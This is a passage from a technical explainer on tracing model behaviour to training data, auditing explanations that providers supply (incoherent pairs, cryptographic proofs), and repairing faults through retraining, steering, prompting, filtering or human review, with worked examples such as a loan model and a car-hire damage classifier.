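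The effect of a whole type of data can also differ greatly from the sum of the effects of its individual blocks. Worked arithmetic examples were common among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and their average score was close to zero. But when Lee and colleagues deleted all of them and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random. Part of this effect may be due to format, since the worked examples were laid out like the test problems.

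A company that fine-tunes a model can practically trace a behaviour by using influence scores or a text search to pick suspect training examples, then retraining without them. Suppose the company whose support assistant recommends a discontinued product finds 40 suspicious tickets among 5,000. It fine-tunes the original model again without those 40, and once more without 40 random tickets as a control. If the assistant recommended the product in 62 of 100 test conversations before retraining, and does so in 60 with the control and 9 without the suspicious tickets, then those tickets caused most of the problem. This conclusion doesn't depend on the influence scores being accurate.

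### Facts, repetition and look-alike documents

People often want to know where a model learned a particular fact, but influence scores are not good at identifying the source. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one small model on Wikipedia and a second on the same text without the sentences that linked the two names in each fact, such as Paris and France. The first model learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that the text supported. The second still got about 400 of those right. Some of these facts may have remained in sentences that the filter missed, and the model may have guessed others from general patterns.

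Sindlinger and colleagues then looked at the 261 facts that only the full model got right, so deleting the sentences had clearly made a difference. Even for these, only 19% of the ten sentences that K-FAC ranked highest contained both names, and 66% contained just one. Very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked high, partly because of how the software scales its scores. Grammar was easier to trace. Up to 86% of the top ten sentences for one construction were examples of it, compared with 30% for another.

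This problem persists in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work that applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. In that work, documents that supported a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons by fine-tuning a 4-billion-weight model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents the model had learned each fact from. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found less than 10% of the right documents, and EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. When the team added irrelevant documents worded like the test questions, TRAK found almost none of the right ones.

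Much of the trouble came from the measure of error. Language models normally train on the error −log p, where p is the probability of the correct next word. Once a model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1 and the gradient for the word that states the fact almost disappears. Yu and colleagues replaced the error with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). The two gradients are related by

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

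When a model gives a word a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the usual error measure is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient, so the most informative word in a document contributes very little to the document's score. Yu and colleagues switched to log-odds and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. On one of the harder tests, these changes raised the success rate of a simple gradient method from 1% to 100%. On an independent set of facts, they removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, which lowered accuracy by 8% with the usual error measure and by 40% with log-odds.

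BM25, which only compares words, did well throughout these tests, partly because each invented fact contained distinctive words. It takes so little compute that it is worth trying before any gradient method. An investigator who tries several methods should report all of them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports a claim about whose data influenced a model and omit results that contradict it. That risk is greatest when money depends on the answer, as in a dispute over payment for training data.

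### What can be learned without the training data

Most people who use an open model have no training data to run these methods on, but they can still collect indirect evidence.

Developers often disclose little about their training data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scores models on 24 points of disclosure about their pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. Llama 3.1 scored 8, Qwen 3 scored 5 and Gemma 3 scored 4, and none scored any points for disclosing how the developer acquired its data. Even a brief description can still rule out a source. If a model card gives March 2025 as the end date of the training text, the model cannot have learned from that text about a rent law passed that June.

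An investigator who can't see a developer's training data can search a public corpus instead. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open collection of three trillion tokens, which the Allen Institute for AI used to train an early OLMo model. If an odd legal phrase in an assistant's answer occurs hundreds of times in Dolma, it was widely available, and another developer that collected web text probably has it too. The search can't show that a particular document was in the other developer's data, and if the phrase is missing from Dolma, that developer may still have had it from a licensed source. The investigator could also run an attribution method on an OLMo model and its data, but given Lee and colleagues' results, she has little reason to expect the same documents to matter in a different model.

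Investigators can also test whether a model has seen a particular text by comparing the probability the model gives that text with the probability it gives similar texts it cannot have seen. This comparison can easily mislead, because a text may also score high if it uses common phrases or if other documents quote it.

A publisher that plans ahead can avoid the first problem. Suppose it writes ten equally natural versions of one sentence in each of 20 articles and chooses at random which version to publish. A model that was not trained on the articles should assign the highest probability to the published version for about two of the 20. If a model does so for 12, the probability of so many matches by chance is less than one in ten million. The publisher can then be confident that the model was trained on the articles or copies of them, but it still does not know whether they affected any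 particular answer.

This test needs the probabilities that the model assigns to words the publisher has chosen, and hosted models generally do not return them. The publisher can instead give a hosted model the start of an article and check whether it continues the article word for word. A long, distinctive match is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, provided the service did not look it up while answering. A failure to match is only weak evidence that the article was absent, because models cannot reproduce most of their training text.

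Fine-tuning data can leave clues in the activations. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated pieces of text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

difference = average of (activation after tuning − activation before tuning)

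Because the texts were unrelated to the tuning data, the difference that remained after averaging was a constant shift that tuning had added to the model. Minder and colleagues converted this difference into words. For a model tuned on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". They also added the difference to the tuned model's activations while it generated text, which made the output resemble the tuning data.

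They gave this evidence to an AI investigator and asked it to work out what each model had been tuned on. It identified the general purpose of the tuning more than twice as well as investigators that could only chat with the models, and the specific details more than 30 times as well. The study covered 33 tuned models, based on seven original models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. A company that buys a tuned version of an open model could use the same method to check what the seller trained it on, if it can obtain the original.

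The trace shows what the model learned, which may differ from what the data contained. One of the 33 models was tuned only on sequences of numbers, which another model had written in a way that passed on a preference for cats. Its activation difference produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the AI investigator wrongly concluded that the tuning data was about cats and other pets. The trace also mostly disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary pretraining text into the tuning data, so a seller who tunes a model on a broad mixture may leave no trace for a buyer to find.

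## Checking an explanation supplied by the provider

So far, the person who wanted an explanation has produced it herself. Often the company that runs the system supplies it instead, and the company may prefer some explanations to others. For example, an applicant who is refused a loan could use an honest explanation to prove discrimination in court. The bank therefore has an incentive to give her an explanation she can't contest (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025, *ExpProof*).

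### What one explanation can establish

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) asks whether a customer can detect a false explanation from a company. It compares the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them another reason. The paper divides a model's input fields into permitted ones, such as income, and forbidden ones, such as age. The customer sees only the decision and the explanation. The explanation must state a condition that leads to the decision, so she can check whether she meets the condition and whether the decision matches.

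Even under these rules, one decision with one explanation cannot show that the company ignored the forbidden fields, because some acceptable rule always fits a single case. Suppose a lender refuses a 62-year-old with an income of 28,000 and cites her income. Her refusal fits a rule that refuses everyone with an income below 30,000, but it also fits a rule that refuses everyone over 60. The explanation may well be true, but she can't tell from her own case. Le Merrer and Trédan deliberately made their assumptions strict, because a vague or incomplete explanation would be even harder to check.

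If two applications match in every permitted field but receive different decisions, the lender must have used something else. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair. They prove that a model has at least one such pair if and only if it uses a forbidden field. But failing to find a pair doesn't prove that the model uses only permitted fields unless someone has tested every possible application.

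Incoherent pairs were rare in German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 bank customers with 24 fields each. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on it to predict credit risk, and treated four fields as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They took 50 customers and replaced each one's forbidden values with those of each of the other 49. Replacing all four values reversed the prediction in 4.25% of cases on average. Replacing only one reversed it least often for sex and marital status (0.27%) and most often for being a foreigner (2.27%). Putting a random value in one forbidden field reversed the prediction in 8.09% of cases, but it created odd profiles that a lender might recognise as tests.

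The rates are low partly because these fields seldom decided the outcome. Le Merrer and Trédan expect stronger discrimination to produce more incoherent pairs. A low rate can still affect many people. At a rate of 4.25%, swapping the four fields would reverse about 425 of a lender's 10,000 decisions.

Standard attribution methods such as LIME and Shapley values can also be misled, so a well-known method does not make an explanation trustworthy.

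### Testing pairs of inputs

Anyone who can query the system can look for incoherent pairs by submitting two applications that differ only in the suspect feature. If a share p of such checks would reveal an inconsistency, the probability that n independent checks reveal at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, a tester who runs 100 checks has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of finding at least one inconsistency. To raise that chance to 95%, she needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 checks, which use 598 applications because each check compares a pair. If all 299 pairs agree, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such pairs would differ, but she can't conclude that none would.

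She should plan for more checks than the number calculated from an average rate. At 4.25%, the formula gives 107 checks for 99% confidence, while Le Merrer and Trédan estimate 160. The rate also varied widely among their models, and a model with a rate of 1% would need 459 checks.

Far fewer checks are needed if the service returns a score. Suppose the invented credit model from earlier also subtracted 0.2 from the log-odds of everyone over 60. The decision would change only for those close to the threshold, but the probability would change for everyone over 60. An applicant with a 60% chance of repayment at 59 would have a 55% chance at 61, so a single pair of applications differing only in age would reveal the rule.

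If the service returns only decisions, the tester can use the same halving search as for a counterfactual explanation to find the income at which approval begins. If approval begins at 41,000 for a 40-year-old and at 43,500 for a 62-year-old whose application is otherwise the same, about 20 queries are enough to show that age affects the decision.

Paired tests miss some kinds of discrimination. If the lender penalises a short credit history, which is more common among young people, changing only the age will have no effect. A tester also can't vary a field she doesn't know about, and there may be many. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a study of Facebook's advertising that observed up to 893 features. The company may also block an account that sends hundreds of nearly identical requests.

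A counterfactual explanation is the easiest kind to check, because it predicts what the system will do. If the lender's letter says that three years at one address would have led to approval, the applicant can reapply with proof of three years. A second refusal means the explanation was wrong or is out of date. Approval shows the change was enough, but her age may still have played a part. *XAudit* (2022), a theoretical study of auditors who query a model for decisions and explanations, found counterfactual explanations extremely helpful for testing whether a model is sensitive to a feature.

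### Comparing explanations across people

One applicant would struggle to submit 299 pairs, but many applicants can pool their letters. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) measures two properties that they could check. Consistency means that people who receive the same explanation receive the same decision. Sufficiency means that everyone who meets the condition stated in an explanation receives the same decision, even if some of them got a different explanation. If the lender refused one person for having an income below 30,000 and approved another with 28,000, an income below 30,000 was not sufficient for refusal.

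Checking an explanation against other decisions works best when the explanation covers many people. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies explanations that pair a simple rule with a region around one person where the rule should hold. An auditor can test the rule only on other people in that region, and in practice the regions are often tiny. Suppose a region covers half of all applicants on each of 20 unrelated fields. It contains 0.5²⁰ of them, or about one in a million, so finding ten people to compare would take more than ten million decisions on average.

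Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't audit such explanations when a model has many input fields, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Their proof assumes that auditors receive a random sample of cases. It doesn't cover a tester who can write her own applications and put as many as she likes inside the region where an explanation applies. It also doesn't cover Shapley values, which don't come with a region.

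### Recomputing the explanation

An auditor with inspection rights can recalculate the explanation, but she must first confirm that she has the model that made the decision. The provider can help by storing with each decision a hash of the model's file, which is a short code that changes if any weight changes. If the stored hash matches the hash of her copy, she reruns the logged application and checks that it returns the recorded score. She then applies the explanation method with the provider's settings, and again with background data she chooses, because the background data alone can change which feature ranks first.

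An auditor's scores may differ from the provider's because both used random samples. The algorithm in *Verified SHAP* (2026) avoids this problem by computing proven upper and lower limits on a neural network's Shapley values. If it proves that a feature's score lies between 0.40 and 0.45 and the provider reported 0.10, the provider's figure is wrong, whatever the cause. The paper presents the algorithm as a first step towards exact values, so an auditor of a large model will probably still rely on repeated samples.

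Recomputing a data attribution could take thousands of training runs. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes a protocol in which the provider does that work and the auditor checks it with far fewer retrainings. The number of retrainings the auditor needs doesn't grow with the size of the training set, but it is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the error she will tolerate, so halving that tolerance takes four times as many runs.

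### Proofs about a model nobody can open

An applicant who can neither query nor inspect the model may still be able to check a cryptographic proof. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the provider can't later substitute other weights that match it. With each decision, the provider sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers involved.

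Yadav and colleagues built a system for LIME that proves the decision and the explanation came from the same committed model. LIME needs randomly altered copies of the application. The lender and the applicant each contribute a random number to generate them, so neither can choose a convenient sample. To save computation, the proof shows only that LIME's formula fits almost as well as the best possible one, instead of repeating the search for it.

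*Cognitive oracles* (Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto, 2026) does something similar for an image explanation, which marks the parts of a picture that raised a model's score. The model compares satellite photographs to detect vegetation loss, and the explanations are meant to help jurors settle disputes about carbon credits. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) surveys proofs for much larger models, but those proofs cover only the model's output.

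| System | What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpProof, standard LIME | Output and explanation | Neural network with two layers of 16 units | At most about 1.5 minutes |
| ExpProof, LIME applied at the decision boundary | Output and explanation | The same | About 5 minutes |
| Esposito and colleagues | Image explanation | Neural network with 463 weights | Over 2 hours |
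| zkPyTorch | Output only | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 150 seconds per token |
| zkLLM | Output only | Language model, 13 billion weights | Under 15 minutes |

The systems ran on different computers, so only large differences in the table are meaningful. Checking a proof of an explanation is quick, taking 0.12 seconds for standard LIME and under half a second for the combined image proof. Producing one is harder. Esposito and colleagues could calculate their image explanation in about 4 seconds, but combining the proofs took 7,950 seconds and required a key of more than 35 GB. They estimate that the proof would be worthwhile only if about 2,250 jurors would otherwise have recomputed the explanation, and they call the proof uneconomical.

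Proving explanations is much further from practical use for language models, because each explanation requires many outputs. Yadav and colleagues used 300 altered copies of the input for each LIME explanation. At 15 minutes per output, proving 300 outputs of the 13-billion-weight model would take about three days. *Beyond Training* found that none of the four vendors it studied sells proofs of even single outputs, and describes the cost for frontier models as orders of magnitude beyond commercial viability.

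A valid proof shows only that the lender ran LIME correctly, and a correct LIME calculation can still give a misleading account of the model. It doesn't show that the lender trained the model honestly. Yadav and colleagues say that would require a separate proof of training. *ZKBoost* (2026) offers one for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

Someone who only wants to know whether a model is fair may not need an explanation. *FairZK* (2025) proves a fairness score directly, and for a neural network the work this takes grows at about the same rate as the work of proving a single output. The person checking the proof learns the model's layout but not its weights.

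### When an honest explanation is wrong

An honest provider's explanation is still worth checking, because it can be false by mistake, and the tests that detect deception will often reveal the mistake too. But most providers are not trying to deceive anyone, which is a good reason not to demand cryptographic proofs from all of them. A lender that loses good customers through a faulty form, for example, wants to find the fault, and treating it as an opponent may make it less willing to share its logs.

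Two matching applications can receive different decisions even when the lender is acting in good faith, because the lender updated the model between them or because the model's outputs vary at random. The tester should send both applications close together and repeat any pair that gets different decisions before accusing the lender of using a forbidden field.

A change of model version is probably the easiest cause to overlook. Suppose the lender estimates an applicant's chance of default at 24% and refuses her. She complains after the lender has retrained its model, and an employee calculates Shapley values on the new version. They add 5 points to a base value of 12%, for a total of 17%. The explanation is correct for the new model, but the total doesn't match the 24% on record, so it can't explain the refusal. If the two versions gave the same estimate, only a stored hash or version number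 would show the difference. The lender can avoid the problem by calculating and storing the explanation when it makes the decision. For a hosted model, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests using proofs of output to show customers that they are getting the right version.

A hidden filter can make a decision without the model. Suppose the lender's software refuses every application from a postcode with a recent fraud case, whatever the model's estimate. The employee who writes the refusal letter sees only the model and cites two missed payments. A tester can submit the same application with no missed payments, a high income and a long job history. If the service still refuses it, something other than the stated reason is responsible. Changing the postcode would then identify the filter. An auditor can find it faster by running the model alone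 and comparing its estimate with the decision. If the limit is 20% and an application with an estimate of 11% was refused, something outside the model caused the refusal. A cryptographic proof that covered only the model would not reveal the filter.

The provider may also have calculated the explanation on a different model. A lender whose neural network is slow to explain might train a small decision tree to imitate it and explain the tree instead. The applicant's representative can ask for the tree's decisions on 200 past applications and compare them with the lender's. If they differ on 14, the explanations for those 14 applicants describe decisions that the lender never made. The tree may match the other 186 decisions while relying on different features from the network, so she should also take some of those applications, change the feature that the tree ranks highest, and submit the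 altered applications to the live service. If the tree's decision changes and the service's doesn't, the explanation doesn't describe how the lender's network made its decision.

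## Finding the fault and choosing a repair within reach

An explanation that passes these checks shows what an output depended on, but someone still has to decide what to change. People often can't correct a fault where it began. In the refused-loan case, old training records caused the high estimate, but the lender stopped the refusals by correcting a form.

Suppose a car-hire company buys a model that classifies marks in customers' photographs of returned cars as damage or not damage. Of 10,000 photographs, 1,000 have a date stamp that some camera apps print in the corner. The model misclassifies 30% of the stamped photographs and 5% of the others, which makes 300 + 450 = 750 errors, or 7.5%. The company can query the model and change its own service, but it can't retrain the model.

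Debugging is a common reason to use explanations. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 52.9% of respondents gave debugging as a goal, but 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. One way to check a method is to plant a fault in a model and see whether the method reveals it.

### Which explanations reveal which faults

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts faults by where they enter the system. Data contamination is a defect in the training examples or their labels. Model contamination is damage to the weights, such as a coding error that resets some of them. Test-time contamination is an input that is unlike the training data or that the software prepared differently. The researchers planted examples of each in image classifiers and applied up to 15 input attribution methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated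 gradients. These methods map the pixels that mattered to the classifier's prediction.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs, the model's predictions and attribution maps from one of three methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. A sound model got median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 with the three methods.

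| Planted fault | Kind | What the maps showed | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| All birds on sky, all dogs in a bamboo forest | Data | Most methods marked the background | Wavered, with medians of 2, 2 and 3 |
| 10% of training labels flipped | Data | Nearly the same maps as with correct labels | Rejected the model, with medians of 1, 2 and 1 |
| Weights reset to random values | Model | Some methods' maps barely changed | Rejected the model |
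| Inputs of an unfamiliar kind | Test-time | Maps that looked normal, although the ranking of pixels differed | Rejected the model |

The bird-and-dog model could sort empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirms that the background fault was real. How well the maps revealed it depends on the standard. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 on a lenient standard, where 1 means a perfect match. A strict standard expects the map to mark the whole background and none of the animal. On that standard, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the two that had scored highest on the lenient standard scored below 0.1.

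The testers relied mainly on the predictions rather than the maps. This worked for three of the four faults, because the model gave visibly wrong answers. Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* that ordinary accuracy monitoring is enough to catch damaged weights. Explanations matter most when a model gives right answers for wrong reasons, as with the backgrounds. In that case, most testers noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. Adebayo and colleagues caution that anyone can recognise a wrongly labelled dog, so people may rely less on predictions in fields they don't know.

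### Faults that nobody suspects

In the 2020 tests, the researchers knew which background to look for, but an engineer seldom does. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and pictures of dogs. When an image contained the tag, attribution methods marked it almost as strongly for models that didn't use it as for models that did. On hand X-rays, the plain gradient's similarity to a map of the tag alone was 0.65 for a model that used the tag and 0.56 for one that didn't. All the attribution methods performed poorly on the blur.

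In the 2022 study, 200 participants also rated models, and half of them were told beforehand what the fault might be. Those who weren't told did not clearly reject the faulty model, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Their median rating was 3 with each kind and 4 without an explanation. Among those who were told, only users of a method called TCAV rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined, so someone has to think of the concept first.

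*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some methods may detect faults nobody has named in advance. Both papers compare explanations of a faulty model with explanations of a sound one, but an engineer with only one model has no sound version to compare it with.

People who read explanations at random can also easily miss a rare fault. Idahl and colleagues removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a training set. The resulting model did no better than chance on sentences with that word (47.5%), but fewer than 3.3% of sentences contained it. Someone who reads 20 random explanations has at least a 51% chance of seeing none that involve the fault, and would have to read at least 90 to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

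Software can sort similar attribution maps into clusters, so that a person needs to look at only a few from each. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested this with a tool called Spectral Relevance Analysis, which worked poorly when the misleading feature was complex or the affected group was very small. Comparing error rates between groups is simpler, provided someone has recorded the right groups. The car-hire company would find the gap between 30% and 5% only if it thought to separate the stamped photographs from the rest.

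### Confirming the cause with queries

A high error rate among stamped photographs doesn't prove that the stamp causes the errors. The apps that print stamps may run mostly on old phones with poor cameras. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes more generally that a high failure rate in a group may come from one misleading cue, several such cues, or a lack of evidence for the right answer.

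The company can test the suspected cause with a measure from the 2022 study that needs only queries and image-editing software. The investigator takes inputs without the suspect feature, adds the feature, and counts how many the model moves into the class she thinks it favours. Adebayo and colleagues called a model faulty if more than 85% moved and sound if fewer than 10% did.

Suppose the company pastes a date stamp onto 200 photographs of damage that the model had read correctly, and the model now reads 90 of them as undamaged. When the company uses a plain grey patch of the same size instead, the model misreads only six. The stamp therefore causes errors, and few of them are due to covering the corner. The 45% error rate falls between the two limits, so the stamp matters but doesn't decide every case. The company then covers the stamps on 200 photographs that came with one, and the errors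 fall from 60 to 11. This is further evidence that the stamps cause errors, and it suggests covering them as a repair.

Only the provider can find out why the model learned this. It might discover that thousands of training photographs came from a dealer's catalogue, all stamped and all showing new cars. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a method that traces an error to regions of training images, not just to whole images. To test it, the researchers added a patch to a growing share of the dog pictures in a training set. As the share rose, the model did worse on ships with the patch and on dogs without it. A provider that finds a misleading feature should check for both kinds of error.

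For text, *UNMASK* (2026) proposes a way to discover such shortcuts and verify that they cause a classifier's decisions.

### Changing the training data

The provider can correct labels, remove examples or add new ones, and then retrain. This acts on the source of the fault but requires the data, the training code and enough money for another run.

Data attribution is better suited than input attribution to finding wrong labels, because input attributions looked nearly the same with right and wrong labels. Idahl and colleagues describe a test in which Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the training labels and used influence scores to help find them. With this method, people have to check only the highest-ranked examples. Deleting those examples automatically would be risky, because a rare but correct example can also have great influence, as the few children in the hospital data did.

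Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, removed examples to improve robots that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Every demonstration in the training set succeeded at its task, yet some still made the robot worse. The researchers ran the trained robot many times and estimated how much each demonstration had raised the probability of the actions it took. They counted this influence as positive when the run succeeded and negative when it failed:

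value of a demonstration = average over runs of (result × its influence on the actions in that run)

A run's result is +1 for success and −1 for failure. If a demonstration has an influence of 0.2 on a successful run and 0.5 on a failed one, its value is (0.2 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.15, so it is a candidate for removal. The full formula also divides by the length of the run. On a simulated benchmark called RoboMimic, training on less than 33% of the data, chosen this way, matched the best existing results. Agia and colleagues report similar gains on real robots. Some common-sense measures of a demonstration's quality did worse than choosing at random. The method needs the training data, the weights and trial runs with known outcomes.

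Adding examples can work better than removing them. If the car-hire model's provider deletes the catalogue, few stamped photographs may remain. The provider could instead paste stamps onto photographs of damaged cars, so that a stamp no longer predicts the answer. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation similarly generates altered images that would change the model's decision and adds them to the training set. In Delzer and Bender's comparison of five repairs for image classifiers, this method improved results most consistently and was the only one that did not require someone to label which images contained the misleading feature.

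Checking the repair is difficult when the affected group is small. Suppose a provider has only ten stamped photographs for testing two retrained models, one that misreads 5% of such photographs and one that misreads 15%. The worse model has a 20% chance of making no mistakes, and the better one has a 40% chance of making at least one. Delzer and Bender found that this shortage of test examples made the choice between models unreliable. Retraining can also change outputs unrelated to the fault, so the provider has to repeat its other tests.

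### Changing the model

Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model on corrected examples without the original training data. This takes less computation than retraining, but the model may lose abilities that the new examples don't exercise. Another approach, Group DRO, trains the model to minimise the error of the worst group (30% for the car-hire model) instead of the average error (7.5%).

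Last-layer retraining is cheaper still. It keeps most of the network fixed and refits only the final step on a small set in which the misleading feature is equally common in every class. Suppose the last layer of the car-hire model calculates

log-odds of damage = 3 × dent − 4 × stamp

where "dent" and "stamp" are activations from the layer before. On balanced examples, the stamp no longer helps to predict damage, so refitting moves the −4 towards zero.

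*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) makes the optimistic case in its title. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy for the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to misleading features. In terms of the formula, one way this could happen is that an earlier layer has already combined the two signals into a single value, such as dent − 0.5 × stamp, and passes on nothing else about the stamp. No choice of multiplier can then separate them.

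In Delzer and Bender's tests, repairs that used explanations generally did better than last-layer retraining and Group DRO, which don't use them. One of the explanation-based repairs finds the direction in the activations that corresponds to the misleading feature and removes it. These results are some of the best evidence that explanations help with repair, although they cover only image classification with little data and very strong misleading features.

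Weight editing changes a few weights directly to correct one behaviour. It builds on the idea that some layers work like a lookup table, in which an activation k (the key) retrieves an output Wk. To make k retrieve a new output v, the simplest edit is

new W = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

For any other activation x, the output shifts by (v − Wk) × (k · x) / (k · k). If k is (1, 0) and x is (0.6, 0.8), then x receives 60% of the correction, whether or not its output was wrong. An engineer who edits the answer to one question therefore has to test related questions too. Orgad and colleagues call such targeted repairs efficient and affordable but not yet fully practical.

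A concept bottleneck model allows a different correction because it first calculates named concepts and then bases its decision on them. If the car-hire model output "scratch: no, dirt: yes", an employee could change "scratch" to "yes" and get a new decision. Each correction repairs only one case, and this is possible only if the builder chose this design and had labels for the concepts.

### Steering compared with prompting

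Steering changes a model's activations while it produces an answer:

new activation = activation + α × direction

The direction represents a concept, and α sets the strength of the change. The weights stay the same, so an engineer can switch the change off, but she needs write access to the activations to apply it.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with simpler methods on two Gemma 2 models. The task was to bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into replies to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

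score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. The researchers also tested how well most of the methods detected a concept in text, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the concept | 0.894 | 0.929, by asking a separate model |
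| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so an engineer who has found where a model represents a faulty concept may still be unable to correct it there. With every steering method, models also followed instructions less well as the steering got stronger.

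In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply that *AxBench* underrated autoencoders because the autoencoders' features were poorly labelled. They relabelled the features by matching them with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site. With these features, autoencoders came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench*, but prompting still did better.

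The comparison with LoRA is somewhat biased towards the autoencoders. The LoRA score comes from the original concepts, and prompting also scored higher on the new ones, possibly because they were simpler. Someone repairing a particular fault also can't choose from the 50 best-matched features, because she needs one for that fault, and it may not exist. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production than in research.

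Both studies measured how well a method adds a topic, but many repairs have to suppress a behaviour, and the ranking could differ for those. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which autoencoders offered the best available trade-off for stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern, in code. Still, a deployer who can use either method should try a prompt first, because it takes minutes and needs no access to the model's internals.

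### Changing the service around the model

A deployer can change the prompt of a hosted model immediately. The prompt can contain worked examples as well as instructions, and Orgad and colleagues cite research that used influence functions to identify which examples help and which do harm. But a user may find wording that gets around an instruction, and a new instruction can change answers to other questions.

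When a service adds retrieved documents to the prompt, the deployer should test those documents before looking for a fault in the model. Suppose a lease assistant gives tenants the wrong notice period. The company pastes the current rule into the prompt and asks the same question 20 times. If the answers are now right, the search had supplied an old document or none, and the company can correct its files. If the answers are still wrong, the fault is in the prompt or the model.

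Filters block bad outputs without removing their cause. A company whose support assistant recommends a discontinued product could block every reply that mentions the product, but this would also block replies telling customers that it is no longer sold. The company should run any new filter on a few hundred past replies and count how many good ones it would have blocked.

Changing a threshold exchanges one kind of error for another. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 stamped photographs show damage. The model misses 280 of these and wrongly reports damage in 20 of the other 400. The car-hire company then lowers the threshold for stamped photographs from a damage probability of 0.5 to 0.3. Misses fall to 130 and false reports rise to 90, so total errors fall from 300 to 220. But the company would now wrongly charge 70 more customers, which it may consider worse than missing 150 scratches.

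### Retraining, covering the stamp or referring to a person

The company can also send doubtful photographs to its staff. It builds a detector that flags 90% of stamped photographs and mistakenly flags 5% of the others, so staff review 900 + 450 = 1,350 photographs. The model decides the remaining 100 stamped and 8,550 unstamped photographs and makes 30 + 427.5 = 457.5 errors, or about 4.6% of all 10,000.

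Alternatively, software could cover the corner of each flagged photograph before the model sees it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation* studies changes like this, which alter regions of the image but not the trained model. If covering the stamp lowers the error on those 900 photographs to 5% without raising the error on the 450 false alarms, 525 errors remain.

| Response | Errors in 10,000 | Photographs for people to review |
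|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 750 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Provider retrains, and the stamped group falls to 5% | 500 (5.0%) | 0 |
| Company covers the stamps | 525 (5.25%) | 0 |
| Company refers flagged photographs, and reviewers make no mistakes | About 458 (4.6%) | 1,350 |
| Company refers flagged photographs, and reviewers misread 5% | 525 (5.25%) | 1,350 |

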